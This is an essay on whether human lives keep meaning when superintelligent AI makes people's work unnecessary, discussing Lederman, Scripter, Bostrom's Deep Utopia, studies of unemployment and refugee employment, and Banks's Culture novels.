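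However, a superintelligence would probably explain its discoveries better than any person could. Mathematicians would still have to understand them for themselves, as readers of a textbook do now, but they would no longer be needed to help others understand. Helping others was a large part of what Thurston meant by advancing human understanding, so his view is more reassuring for people who want to learn mathematics than for people who want to contribute to it.

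### Mathematics beyond human understanding

People might also be unable to understand the AI's best work, however well the AI explained it. Lederman dreads this most, even more than losing his job. He quotes the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter's fear that AI will become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Lederman knows he is a minor contributor to human knowledge and can't follow all the details of the most important work. But he understands enough to feel part of a shared project, and he thinks he would lose that feeling if the work became completely alien to him.

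The mathematics of 2026 only weakly supports this fear. The Riemann proof is far too long for anyone to read, but it derives from Stepanov's argument, and Alpöge expects others to simplify it greatly. Sauer could recognise his own trick in OpenAI's solutions. So far the main difficulties seem to be that the proofs are long, badly explained and too numerous, and people can address each of these problems. A superintelligence might use concepts that no human can understand, but these results are not evidence that it would.

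Lean can establish that a theorem is true without helping anyone understand why. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as literal and remorseless, which are good qualities in a referee. A person could in principle check any single step of the Riemann proof, because each follows from earlier ones by simple rules, but checking every step this way would still not explain why the proof works.

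Most people already can't follow advanced mathematics, and this doesn't seem to make their lives less meaningful. A bus driver can live happily without knowing what a zeta function is, and if she became curious, a mathematician could tell her roughly what it is and why it matters. If a superintelligence's mathematics were beyond everyone, no human could explain it to her even roughly.

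## Life when nobody's work is needed

Most workers do something that other people need. A bus driver's passengers can't get to the hospital without her or someone like her. If buses drove themselves and machines did every other job as well, she could still drive an old bus round a track for pleasure, and she might have more money and more fun than before. But nobody would need her to drive, and it is an open question whether that would matter.

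### Why being needed might matter

Being needed usually comes with pay or pleasure, so it helps to imagine a case where the need disappears but these stay the same. Suppose a retired teacher reads the newspaper aloud every morning to a blind neighbour. Nobody pays him, and he enjoys it. After a year an operation restores her sight, but she doesn't tell him because she wants to spare his feelings. He reads as well and enjoys it as much as before, yet most people would think less of the second year than of the first. Part of that reaction is to the deception. But if she told him, and he went on reading because they both liked the company, he would still have lost something, because he would no longer be helping her to follow the news.

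Lederman uses the word "service" for work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service is clearly valuable for its own sake, though being first to discover something is not, and that nurses, teachers and even bankers make their own lives better through service. He finds the same thought in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, where the manager of a robot factory promises to free everybody from degrading labour and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service".

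Karl Marx made a bolder claim in his 1844 notebooks. As Lederman summarises it, people who produce things for others come to recognise the others in themselves, and through that recognition they become fully self-conscious and realise their human nature. A carpenter who makes a table for a family, for example, has to think about how they eat and how tall their children are. When the family sits down at it, she can see her work has become part of their lives. If Marx was right, people in a world without needed work could never become fully human. This is hard to believe, since it seems to imply the same about anyone too ill or disabled to produce things for others. Lederman's claim that service is one good among several is more plausible.

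Marx's process seems to require only that the family use the table, not that they would otherwise have gone without one. Most workers today are replaceable in this way. If a nurse resigns, the hospital hires another. But the hospital needs nurses, so nurses as a group are indispensable even if no single nurse is. A superintelligence would make the whole group dispensable. People could still make tables for their friends, but the friends would use them partly as a favour to the carpenter.

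### Lederman's reply

Lederman thinks everyone should agree that something of value would be lost if people's work were no longer needed. He disagrees with pessimists who think the loss would be so great that nothing could make up for it.

One of his reasons, which Danaher shares, is that most work is bad. In 2021 Luo Huazhang, a 31-year-old former factory worker in Sichuan, wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". He couldn't find a job that would leave him time for himself, so he cycled to Tibet and back and then did as he pleased, reading philosophy. The post went viral among overworked young Chinese, which suggests that many people would gladly give up their jobs. But their work may still be useful to others, because a miserable worker can make something that people need.

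Lederman's other reason is moral. He thinks it is narcissistic to be sorry that other people no longer fall ill or need help merely because one can no longer rescue them. This is a fair charge against anyone who would bring those needs back. A doctor who hoped for more malaria so that she could cure it would be monstrous. But a doctor could be delighted that malaria was gone and still think that her life had lost something. Similarly, it is good to forgive, but that gives nobody a reason to hope to be wronged. If the value of service depends on need in the same way, nobody should keep people needy to preserve opportunities for service, even though losing them leaves one fewer way for a life to go well.

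The charge also applies only to needs that involve suffering. A choir can need tenors, and a child can need someone to teach her to ride a bicycle, without anyone suffering. A father who is sad that a machine teaches her better isn't wishing harm on anybody. Lederman accepts something like this, and suggests that with small needs, the value of people helping each other might outweigh the benefit of a robot doing it better.

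He also thinks people could reasonably grieve for the loss of needed work while believing the world was better without it. He compares this to Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The local dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts and dried chestnuts that have been boiled again, and every hundred yards of the path to the summer pasture has a name. Young people now drive up to the pasture and don't speak the dialect. The old people grieve for that way of life, but they don't want to go back fifty years, when it was harder to be sure of a meal.

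### Work compared with money

Since the Depression, social scientists have studied what people lose when they lose their jobs. In 1933 Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published a study of Marienthal, an Austrian community whose factory had closed. They found that people did less with their free time once it was unlimited. One woman said she wanted to go back to the factory, and not only for the money, because "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". Jahoda later listed five things a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. A person could lose all five at once, though only the shared purpose has much to do with being needed.

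The people of Marienthal had also lost their wages, so their unhappiness could have been due to poverty. Comparing employed and unemployed people raises a further problem, because depression can cause job loss as well as result from it. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* by running an experiment among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who may not legally take formal jobs there. Only 11% of the 745 participants had worked in the previous month.

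The researchers randomly assigned each block of the camps to one of three groups. People in the work group worked about three days a week for eight weeks. Four times a day they walked round their block and marked on a picture sheet what fifteen neighbours were doing. The work took about two and a half hours a day and paid an average of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. People in the cash group received the same amount for answering a five-minute weekly survey. The control group answered the survey for 50 taka.

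The researchers combined seven standardised measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth, into a single well-being score. Compared with the control group, the work group's score rose by 0.21 units. The cash group's rose by 0.06, which could easily have been chance. The job reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, about as much as the 0.26 gap between refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar and those who had not. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, men benefited most.

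After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers real choices about working another week. About two-thirds were willing to do it for free, and most of these would have turned down an easier activity that paid 200 taka, roughly the average refugee's savings.

The job gave people something that money didn't, but it's less clear that they valued being needed. The researchers had told them that aid organisations would use the information to provide better services, but found little evidence that this purpose explained the job's benefit. Contact with neighbours didn't seem to matter much either, and the job didn't change how people spent the rest of their day. The clearest change was that workers felt more valuable to their families. The cash group had as much money to share at home, so perhaps it mattered that the workers had earned theirs. Hussam and colleagues warn that they can't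 settle this because they didn't vary most of these features separately.

Hussam and colleagues note that the cash group's small gain is consistent with recent meta-analyses of cash transfers and mental health, which pool the results of many studies. Both the money and the job made people more satisfied with their lives, but the job improved the other six measures more than the money did. The job lasted only eight weeks, so the experiment can't show whether its benefits would continue for years.

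### Unemployed people who retire

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) uses the retirement of unemployed people as a test, because they have no more work to do after retiring than before. In its typical case, someone who has been out of work for a long time starts to draw a pension. His days stay the same and his income hardly changes. The main difference is that nobody expects him to have a job any more.

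A German survey followed the same people from 1984 to 2009. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who retired from long-term unemployment became more satisfied, by around 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That is about twice the gain newlyweds report, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014). VoxEU's *How retiring makes unemployed happier* reports that retirement returned the unemployed to the level of satisfaction they had before they last lost work.

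This helps to separate three explanations of why unemployment makes people unhappy, because the explanations make different predictions.

| What unemployed people miss | When they retire | When machines do everyone's work |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing something others need | They still miss it | Everyone loses it |
| A structure for the day | They still miss it | People could get it from clubs, classes and games |
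| Standing in a society that expects them to work | They get it back | Nobody loses standing once the expectation has gone |

The German results fit the explanation in the last row best. Hetschko and colleagues also cite a study of Britain in which the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller in regions with higher unemployment, perhaps because being out of work is less shameful when the neighbours are out of work too. Another study they cite found that long-term unemployed people felt about as good over the course of a day as employed people did. They were less satisfied only when they judged their lives as a whole, which is probably when they compare themselves with what society expects.

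The retirement effect may also occur because retired people can stop looking for work. Catherine Rampell, the journalist whose summary Marginal Revolution quotes, suggests that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. If she is right, standing matters less than the German researchers think, but that wouldn't make contribution more important. However, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that the gain was larger for men than for women, which they take to support their view, presumably because people expect men, more than women, to work.

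The refugees are harder to explain this way. Hardly anyone in the camps had a job, so being without one can't have been very shameful, but having one still helped. They may have wanted standing within their family or to contribute to the family. These motives are hard to tell apart, since families tend to respect the people who contribute.

Neither study measured whether people's lives had become more meaningful in the philosophers' sense. A retired man can be satisfied even if nobody needs him, just as the teacher was satisfied while he read to a neighbour who could see. The retired man may also feel that he did his share in the decades before he lost his job. The results therefore count against the claim that people must be unhappy when nobody needs them, but they don't refute Lederman's view that service is good in itself.

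### Income and purpose

If machines did all the work, people could be much richer, and richer people tend to be more satisfied with their lives. But the economist Betsey Stevenson shows in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* that the same isn't true of purpose. She uses a Gallup poll that asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were more likely to say yes, even though life satisfaction was substantially higher in rich countries. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who had studied this pattern earlier, found that the difference in meaning disappeared once they accounted for how religious people were.

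Frey (2026), in *Life Matters*, cites Stevenson's analysis to argue that abundance won't supply meaning by itself, and Stevenson's figures support that. Frey also suggests that rich societies may report more comfort without more purpose because meaning comes from effort, and comfort removes the need for it. The figures give this explanation much less support, since religion already accounts for the difference between countries.

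Surveys within a single country are more relevant to being needed. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people how much *ikigai* they felt, a word for whatever makes life worth living. Richer people reported slightly more of it, but volunteering and community activities mattered much more. This could be because volunteers know that others rely on them, though people who already have purpose may also be more likely to volunteer. Stevenson mentions another study in which workers on lower incomes felt more purpose after they retired, and their jobs may have been getting in the way of it. For example, a cleaner who stops working nights might have more time for her grandchildren, who need her more than her employer did.

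Frey thinks new institutions, which he calls "meaning infrastructure", will have to provide what jobs now provide, as unions, churches and professions have done. People who turn up reliably would get a say, and people who take responsibility for a shared task would get authority over it. This could work well where people still govern themselves, because a town council, for example, would need people to make real decisions. If AI made those decisions too, the institutions could offer authority over little more than activities such as choirs and chess clubs.

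### A society where nobody works

Nobody has been able to study a society where everyone knows that nobody's work is needed. All these studies come from societies where other people's work was needed. Farmers grew the refugees' rice, and German workers paid for retirees' pensions.

Evidence from retired and unemployed people today could be misleading in either direction. If unemployed people mainly suffer from a loss of standing, they should suffer less when nobody has a job. Scripter reports that Bostrom makes this point about a world where people stopped working long ago. But retired and unemployed people today may be content partly because their spouses can't manage without them, or because the clubs they run would close if they left. A capable enough machine would take over these roles too.

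The closest precedent in Stevenson's history is the arrival of washing machines and vacuum cleaners. At first they raised standards more than they saved time. In 1965 American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. Women were working just as hard at chores that had become less necessary, and many began to wonder what the work was for. Betty Friedan called this the "problem that has no name" in 1963. She proposed that women build their lives around other things, including education, civic life, creative work and paid jobs. By the end of the century 60% of American women were in the labour force, up from less than a third.

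Those women had alternatives, because employers needed their labour and their towns had schools and councils to run. If AI did everything important, people whose work had become pointless would find the alternatives pointless too, except for activities that never depended on being useful.

### The generation in between

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, expect people to adapt. Lederman quotes Amodei, who suggests that hunter-gatherers "might have imagined that life is meaningless without hunting" and would have thought our well-fed society had no purpose. Altman argues similarly that today's jobs would look fake to a subsistence farmer. Future jobs may look fake to us, but he has no doubt that they will feel "incredibly important and satisfying" to the people who do them.

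The comparison is reassuring about people's ability to find new interests, but less so about whether they will be needed. When people stopped hunting, they took up other work that others depended on, such as farming and later nursing and engineering. Altman's prediction is about how the jobs will feel. That might be enough for a subjectivist about meaning, but a job that only seems important wouldn't provide the good that Lederman finds in service.

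The economist Susskind gives a more careful version of the optimistic view. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), he argues that the link between work and meaning depends on the person, the job and the period of history. People may find meaning in work now because they spend most of their time on it. If they spent that time on something else, they might find meaning there.

Scripter accepts all this but argues that it is little comfort to people who lose their jobs in the meantime. They would still live in a society built around work, and he cites the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks such a society makes people without jobs see themselves as freeloaders. He adds that employers give people the means to do things for others that they could hardly do alone, such as building a bridge.

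Scripter's main argument concerns people's own histories. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that each person has "ground projects" that give them a reason to go on living. People develop these over many years and can't replace them at will. If self-driving lorries suddenly replaced long-distance drivers, a man who has spent thirty years on the road and thinks of himself as a trucker would lose both his job and the way of life that went with it. He could take up the cello, but he might not care about music, he has no training, and the habits that made him a good trucker may not help. A source of meaning can exist without a particular person being able to use it, which Scripter calls the accessibility problem.

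Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning, from a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source. A trucker whose job is automated suffers both. The whack leaves him no time to adapt, and the wipe means he can't find a similar job elsewhere. This suggests that much of the harm depends on how quickly the jobs disappear. If companies stopped training new drivers but let the existing ones work until they retired, the occupation would disappear without ruining anyone's plans. Lederman makes a similar point about household machines, which people could get used to one at a time over a lifetime. For this reason, Scripter has some sympathy with proposals to slow AI down. He doubts that a basic income would be enough, since it replaces only the wages.

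Scripter's argument is convincing for people who are strongly attached to their work. It applies less to those who dislike their jobs and might be glad to lose them. It also doesn't conflict with what Amodei and Altman expect in the long run, since Scripter agrees with Lederman that later generations who have never known work may have nothing to mourn.

People can lack something without missing it. Young people in Val Camonica don't miss the place names along the path to the pasture, because they never learned them. If service is good in itself, children born after work is no longer needed will lack that good too, however happy they are. Lederman expects love, friendship and new works of art to more than make up for this loss. He still doubts that he could be proud of such a life, because his parents brought him up to be useful.

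## Bostrom's solved world

Lederman counts on love and friendship, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks machines could also take over much of what people now do for those they love. Bostrom is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom 2024), he supposes instead that people build superintelligence safely, use it well, and end up in what he calls a solved world.

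In this odd book, an older, fictional Bostrom gives a week of lectures while students interrupt him, and a dean stops the last one before he can reveal the meaning of life. The real Bostrom says he didn't write the book to defend a thesis, and it contains many more suggestions than conclusions.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy" and thinks people could cope with it. According to Hammerton's review, also called *Deep Utopia* (2024), he proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to live well without employment, through activities such as art, sport, nature and conversation. On a New York Times podcast, quoted in The AI Philosopher's *Nick Bostrom’s AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*, he said that young children and healthy retired people with enough money don't work and often have great lives. He told Wired in 2026 that humanity might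 enter a kind of great retirement. According to CafeF's *AI tiêu diệt loài người*, he also described present society as partial slavery because people spend most of their waking hours on jobs they dislike.

The AI Philosopher objects that other people work to support children and the retired, and that the children will do the same later. Danaher's reply to the charge of selfishness also answers this objection, since machines would do that work. But the retired people Bostrom describes spend time with their grandchildren, so many of them are still needed.

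Deep redundancy is worse, because people also lose their practical reasons for what they do outside work. Someone who jogs to stay fit could have tiny machines condition her muscles while she slept. A man who wanted to learn Portuguese could have an AI edit it into his brain. A shopper who spends Saturdays looking for the right lamp would get a better one from an AI that knew her taste. When this is true of nearly everything people do, they are in what Bostrom calls the post-instrumental condition.

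People value many activities partly for practical reasons, even when they think they value them for their own sake. A jogger who sincerely loves running may still stop going out in sleet once running no longer helps her heart. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, Bostrom compares practical necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. He wonders whether people without them would keep any shape or become "contented pleasure blobs".

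Hammerton expects many readers to think these questions can wait. Bostrom answers that civilisation may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants, and that extreme cases show what people's values consist of, much as a particle accelerator shows what matter consists of. He seems to have become more confident that the choice is close. In 2025 he said that AI was "all happening now" and that the world looked to be on track for human-level AI, as Al-Sibai (2025) reports in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*.

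### Plasticity

Bostrom's world is also plastic, meaning that people can reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds almost at will. He calls the power to change oneself "autopotency" (*New Book Summary*). Bayesian Investor's *Book review* describes one of his examples, a substitute for pain. People who can't feel pain often have poor health, since pain warns of danger. Bostrom imagines an invisible layer of sensors over the skin that would pull a person's hand off a hot plate without causing pain.

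Suits's grasshopper feared that people who knew their carpentry was useless couldn't go on caring about it. In a plastic world, they could take a pill to care as much as they liked, or to get rid of boredom. The writer Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, points out that people might still feel happy and full of purpose and be mistaken. A pure subjectivist about meaning would see no mistake, but everyone else needs to know which of these feelings would be justified.

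Plasticity also threatens self-fashioning, Lederman's term for the work of becoming a particular person with one's own kind of patience, humour and taste. Lederman thinks no machine can take this work away, but very little of it is left if a short-tempered man can have patience installed in a few hours. He would still have to decide how patient to be, though an AI might give him good advice about that too.

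### Childcare

Bostrom suggests that parents who love their children might let a robot take over even reading with them. Suppose a father reads with his six-year-old daughter every evening, and one night, tired, he snaps at her when she guesses at the same word for the fourth time. A robot would never snap, and it would notice that she confuses *b* with *d* and pick a book that helped. As Lederman retells the argument, a father who would lose his temper when the robot wouldn't is simply being selfish if he gets in its way.

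Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* gives a harsher version, in which all "D.I.Y. parenting" (Bostrom's term) would do the child some harm. "Harm" seems the wrong word, because it compares the father with the best carer available. A couple down the road may be richer and more patient, and nobody thinks he harms his daughter by not giving her to them. But moving in with them would separate her from people she loves, whereas the robot could take over only at story time, so he could still be selfish to refuse its help.

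Lederman replies that at least some care meets only small needs, where helping each other may be worth more than a robot's greater skill. This explains why we would condemn a father who insisted on taking out his daughter's appendix himself because he valued the closeness, but not one who read her a story badly, which does her little harm.

Small needs add up, though, and ten years of sharp words might do lasting damage even though a single one doesn't. Lederman's answer is convincing for a father who is somewhat worse than the robot at things that matter a little. It doesn't help a father whose faults will shape his daughter's life, and even a good parent may have a few such faults. Lederman himself calls it a hard question.

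The daughter may also want her father himself. The Independent reports that Bostrom's world has a few exceptions to AI's superiority, such as a drawing that parents want because their own child made it. A bedtime story could be an exception for the same reason. But if a robot had read to a girl since birth, she might want the robot. The daughter's wish for her father comes from the evenings he has already spent with her, so it gives him a good reason to keep reading to her but little reason to have started.

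Friends could become redundant in a similar way. Greenberg mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but can't say the same about all her friends. Bostrom understands why people find the idea of artificial companions repellent, and suspects the reaction is partly generational. Greenberg says he would care whether the companion was conscious. Bostrom replies that people might eventually stop thinking about that, and that some companions might be conscious.

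Lederman adds that parents who never changed a nappy could still love their children. That is surely true, as plenty of fathers in the past showed, but most people would want to do more for their children than those fathers did.

### Pleasure, beauty and games

Bostrom replies by starting with an empty world and adding one kind of value at a time. He leaves out the end of disease and other misery, which may be the greatest benefit, although he thinks that alone might be reason enough to want a solved world.

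Bostrom begins with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss it too quickly because they picture a drug addict on a filthy mattress, and that many would change their minds if they could sample what would be on offer. He says pleasure might even be the most important single thing. A hedonist would need nothing more. Utopians could also have the pleasure without the false beliefs of someone in Nozick's experience machine. But a person in constant bliss needn't notice or do anything.

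Next Bostrom ties the pleasure to something worth attention, such as a beautiful landscape or an important truth. He calls this "experience texture" and compares it to the traditional heaven, where souls contemplate God and rejoice. Plasticity would deepen the experience, because people could give themselves a great critic's feeling for literature. They might eventually run out of profound truths that a human mind can grasp, but he suggests they could still enjoy tea, since the 162,330th cup, on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one a century earlier.

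This might already give people some meaning on Wolf's theory, because she counts honouring a valuable thing as a way of engaging with it, but they would still spend their lives as spectators.

So Bostrom adds activities that people value for their own sake. Alexander illustrates an easy-going version with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog and sits by the fire with a Jane Austen novel. A robot could exercise the dog, but then the man would miss his walk. He is really doing things and seems happy, but nothing he does is difficult.

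People need what Bostrom calls artificial purpose in order to face difficulty. They adopt an arbitrary goal and rule out the shortcuts, as players do in one of Suits's games. An AI could design challenges to fit each person's abilities. If Hurka and Bradford are right about difficulty, completing these challenges would be a real achievement, even though nobody else would need it done.

In Watson's *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, Bostrom says that many people base their self-esteem on contributing something or looking after others, and that they will no longer be able to if AI surpasses them in every field. CafeF reports that he also said his own contribution might come to feel meaningless if AI wrote better philosophy papers than he did.

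### Needs created on purpose

To show that useful purposes could survive, Bostrom imagines two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do some particular thing personally. This gives A a purpose that no machine can take over, because B's wish wouldn't be met if a machine did the thing. Bostrom adds that people could set this up deliberately, as a gift. One friend could arrange to be happier if the other did something, which would give the other a reason to do it.

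Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. In his version, Ana pledges to be sad unless Ben climbs Everest, and if she can't make herself sad enough, she has her brain altered. Ben then has to climb the mountain to rescue her from misery. Ana benefits too, because she makes a positive difference by giving Ben something to do.

After the operation, Ana's sadness is as real as anyone's, and Ben's climb would end it. Her need is real even though she created it on purpose, just as a baby's hunger is real even when its parents chose to have a child.

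But a doctor could help Ana more easily by reversing the operation in an afternoon, and the only reason not to is that Ben would then have nothing to do. Her refusal of the cure works like the rule that forbids golfers to carry the ball to the hole. Ben is meeting a real need, but he and Ana keep the need going for the sake of the climb, so in effect they are playing a game with her happiness as the stake. A baby's hunger is different because the parents don't keep the baby hungry to give themselves something to do.

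It is also a poor present. If a woman told Ben that she would be miserable until he climbed a mountain, he could fairly call it blackmail. And if he turned back below the summit, the world would contain suffering that it otherwise wouldn't. Lederman's complaint about people who are sorry that others no longer need rescuing applies fully here.

Bostrom admits that the case of A and B is "a little bit hokey" but thinks that subtler versions are common. Greenberg's example is a wedding speech. A couple who ask an old friend to speak would be disappointed if an AI had written the speech, however good it was. They want to know what he thinks of them, which only he can tell them, and they didn't acquire this wish in order to keep him busy. They need him in the full sense, though for something fairly small.

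Traditions can create such needs for whole communities. If robots performed a village's rituals, such as the Aymara's ceremonial dance, the villagers wouldn't have kept up the tradition. Alexander adds that nobody can send a robot to fast on Yom Kippur in their place. A nonreligious person might honour a grandmother who had hoped her descendants would remember her.

Bostrom groups these with what he calls quiet values, which include giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but can't be seen until the sun goes down. People are right to give the quiet values little attention while there is cruelty and disease to fight. He thinks it would make sense to care about them much more once the urgent problems are gone.

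This is probably his best answer to the problem of no longer being needed, because it relies on wants that people already have for good reasons. But Alexander doubts that anyone in the solved world could contribute anything interesting to the lives of many living people, though he observes that most people don't do so now. The wants might also not last. For example, a couple who had grown up with artificial friends might ask one of them to give the speech.

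### Meaning without usefulness

Bostrom distinguishes purpose from meaning. He tells Greenberg that a person has a purpose if there is something worthwhile to achieve that takes effort over time and draws on the person's abilities. By that standard, a life in the solved world might have less purpose than most lives do now, but it wouldn't necessarily have less meaning.

Hammerton explains how Bostrom reaches this view through Metz's theory. Bostrom accepts that life in the solved world would lack a crucial ingredient under this theory, which requires people to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. This conclusion is gloomier than one might expect from Metz's emphasis on exercising one's reason. But Bostrom points out that people could still be oriented towards the good by being virtuous and loving the good things around them, and that they would have better opportunities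 for this than we do. He asks why that shouldn't be enough.

His own theory is that meaning is "encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose has to take in a person's life as a whole and come from something beyond that life. A keen golfer has a purpose on Saturday mornings, but it doesn't encompass the rest of her week or connect her to much beyond the game. A nun who spends her days in prayer may produce nothing measurable, but her life could still meet both conditions fully if God exists and deserves her devotion. Someone without religion might meet them through a lifelong love of the natural world.

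Hammerton thinks Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows for highly meaningful lives in utopia, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory against its rivals. Wolf might accept most of the theory. A consequentialist such as Singer would say that the nun has done no good, and Bostrom's theory gives him no reason to change his mind.

Hammerton's second complaint is that Bostrom suggests the pleasures and beauty of utopian lives might compensate for any loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. A reader who prizes being useful and a reader who prizes bliss can both finish the book without changing their minds. Hammerton imagines Bostrom replying that he never meant to go into the technicalities of value theory. That is a reasonable excuse, but without some account of how to weigh these goods, it is hard to tell whether the solved world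 would be worth any loss of meaning.

Bostrom's recent work makes the gap matter more. In a paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he calculates that it could raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had up to a 97% chance of killing everyone. According to Exame's *Todos morrem mesmo* (2026), he assumes that if things went well, people would live for about 1,400 years on average. Three per cent of 1,400 is 42, roughly the number of years an average person has left today. He doesn't recommend taking such a gamble at once, and much of the paper is about how long to wait.

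This calculation counts years of life, so anyone who acts on it must think those years would be worth living. Bostrom evidently expects them to be. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the Wired interview in which he calls himself a "fretful optimist". Someone who thinks 1,400 years of not being needed would be worse than forty years of being needed should reject the gamble even at much better odds.

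### Sport when the results are known

Alexander doubts that even games would survive. Suppose scientists understood weightlifting completely. A man could send off his genes, and a computer that is never wrong would give him the best training programme and predict exactly how much he would lift in two years. A handful of people with the right genes would compete to follow their programmes most exactly, and one would lose because he missed a session to go to his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, since gusts of wind affect the ball, but bookmakers would know the odds precisely.

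Plasticity makes the problem worse. If people had artificial bodies, whoever had the best one would win, and the main skill would be arguing about which bodies the rules allowed.

The point about bodies has a fairly easy answer, since some sailing races already require everyone to use the same model of boat. The prediction is a more serious problem, at least for spectators, who want to be surprised, but it may matter less to the athletes. Most people who enter a marathon know that they won't win, and many can guess their time to within a few minutes, but they still have to run it. Following a hard programme for two years also takes a great deal of will, which is half of what Bradford values in achievement. An athlete who would rather not know could decline to ask the computer, as Suits's William Seeker declines to look up the answers.

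### Competition and changing values

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) doubts that the world would be solved, because some things stay scarce however good the technology is. Bostrom himself describes two billionaires who each want the longest yacht in the world, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. Control over other people is scarce in the same way. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underestimates how much these exceptions matter.

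His argument is based on evolution. Sooner or later some advanced AI will copy itself and pass on its traits. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their numbers will grow exponentially. Even if they could use nearly all the energy in a region expanding at almost the speed of light, that energy would be finite, and they would eventually have to compete for it. Someone who wanted to turn a mountain into sweets would have to compete with ten thousand superintelligences that wanted to use it for something else. The competition might be friendly, but it would give everyone something difficult and important to strive for.

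Competition of this kind would do little for human beings, because the contest for the mountain would be between superintelligences and an ordinary person could contribute nothing to it. A benevolent superintelligence that already made the important decisions could also forbid uncontrolled copying. Schwitzgebel thinks futures without such competition would probably be unstable, since a single fast-growing lineage is enough to start it. That may be right if no one is in charge, but if one AI is, the world could stay solved for as long as that AI kept control, and people would depend on it completely.

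Bayesian Investor makes a related complaint that Bostrom raises the danger of population growth making everyone poor again but barely discusses it. Here too, the obvious remedy is for somebody to limit how many descendants people or machines may have, which is a major political decision.

Others object that Bostrom has the wrong people in mind. The economist Robin Hanson argues on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people in such a future are unlikely to share the values of present-day Western academics. He notes that Bostrom says little about honour, or about having descendants as numerous as the stars. Arena Magazine adds that people with the power to change themselves would use it, and might not stay human for long. These are good reasons not to treat Bostrom's list as a forecast, but they weaken his question less. People alive today have to decide whether to aim for such a world, and they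 can judge it only by values they have or could come to have.

### Who governs the solved world

Bostrom says little about politics. Bayesian Investor notes that he concentrates on the technology that might make utopia possible. Bostrom tells Greenberg that the book sets governance aside to ask what comes afterwards. Yet in the same interview he describes governance as a continuous effort by many people, which suggests that the work would continue in utopia, done either by people or by the AI.

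Greenberg asks Bostrom to assume that AI remains under human control to a reasonable degree. People would then still have the final say, at least formally. But if AI does nearly everything better than people, it presumably governs better too, and human effort in government would be redundant, just as jogging would be.

Alexander suggests politics as another source of meaning in utopia, and complains that Bostrom barely mentions it. Many philosophers have considered it the most human activity, and people would still disagree about some things, such as whether to allow places where no machine would rescue a fallen climber. Parliament could survive as a game, as in Suits's utopia, or as one of Bostrom's traditions, but its members would have no more control over their society than the spectators.

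People who want to keep real votes would have to answer a new form of the argument about childcare. If the AI would choose better laws, a citizen who insists on a say seems to put her own wish to take part ahead of her neighbours' interests, like the father who won't let the robot read. Lederman's answer doesn't help her much, because he can defend the father only when little depends on any one story, and people die when a parliament gets a hospital budget wrong.

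## Banks's Culture, a society governed by benevolent machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society whose citizens keep their votes even though machines do nearly everything better than they can. He set nine novels in this society, the Culture, and explained how it works in the essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). About thirty trillion people live there, most of them on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about ten million kilometres in circumference. They usually live for 350 to 400 years, nearly all of it in good health. They have no money, and they rely on manners instead of laws. Anyone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties. Machines do all the necessary work.

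The cleverest machines are the Minds, conscious superintelligences that run the large ships and many of the Orbitals. They are mostly kind, and they seem to like human company. The Culture is therefore close to a world in which a safe and well-meaning AI makes the important decisions. A novel can help readers work out what, if anything, they would dislike about living in such a society, though it can't establish that one is possible.

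### What people decide and what the Minds decide

Anyone in the Culture may call a vote on any issue at any time, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. If an issue is local, the people and machines it affects vote on it. A machine then usually carries out the decision. Humans take turns as liaison officers, but they don't run anything. Banks adds that one of the few rules the Culture follows strictly is that the more someone wants power, the less they should have.

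The Culture's citizens even voted on whether to go to war with the Idirans, a religious empire, with each ship and habitat voting separately. The minority that opposed the war declared itself neutral, and much of it never fully rejoined. Hardly any real country has let its people vote on going to war, let alone allowed the losing side to opt out.

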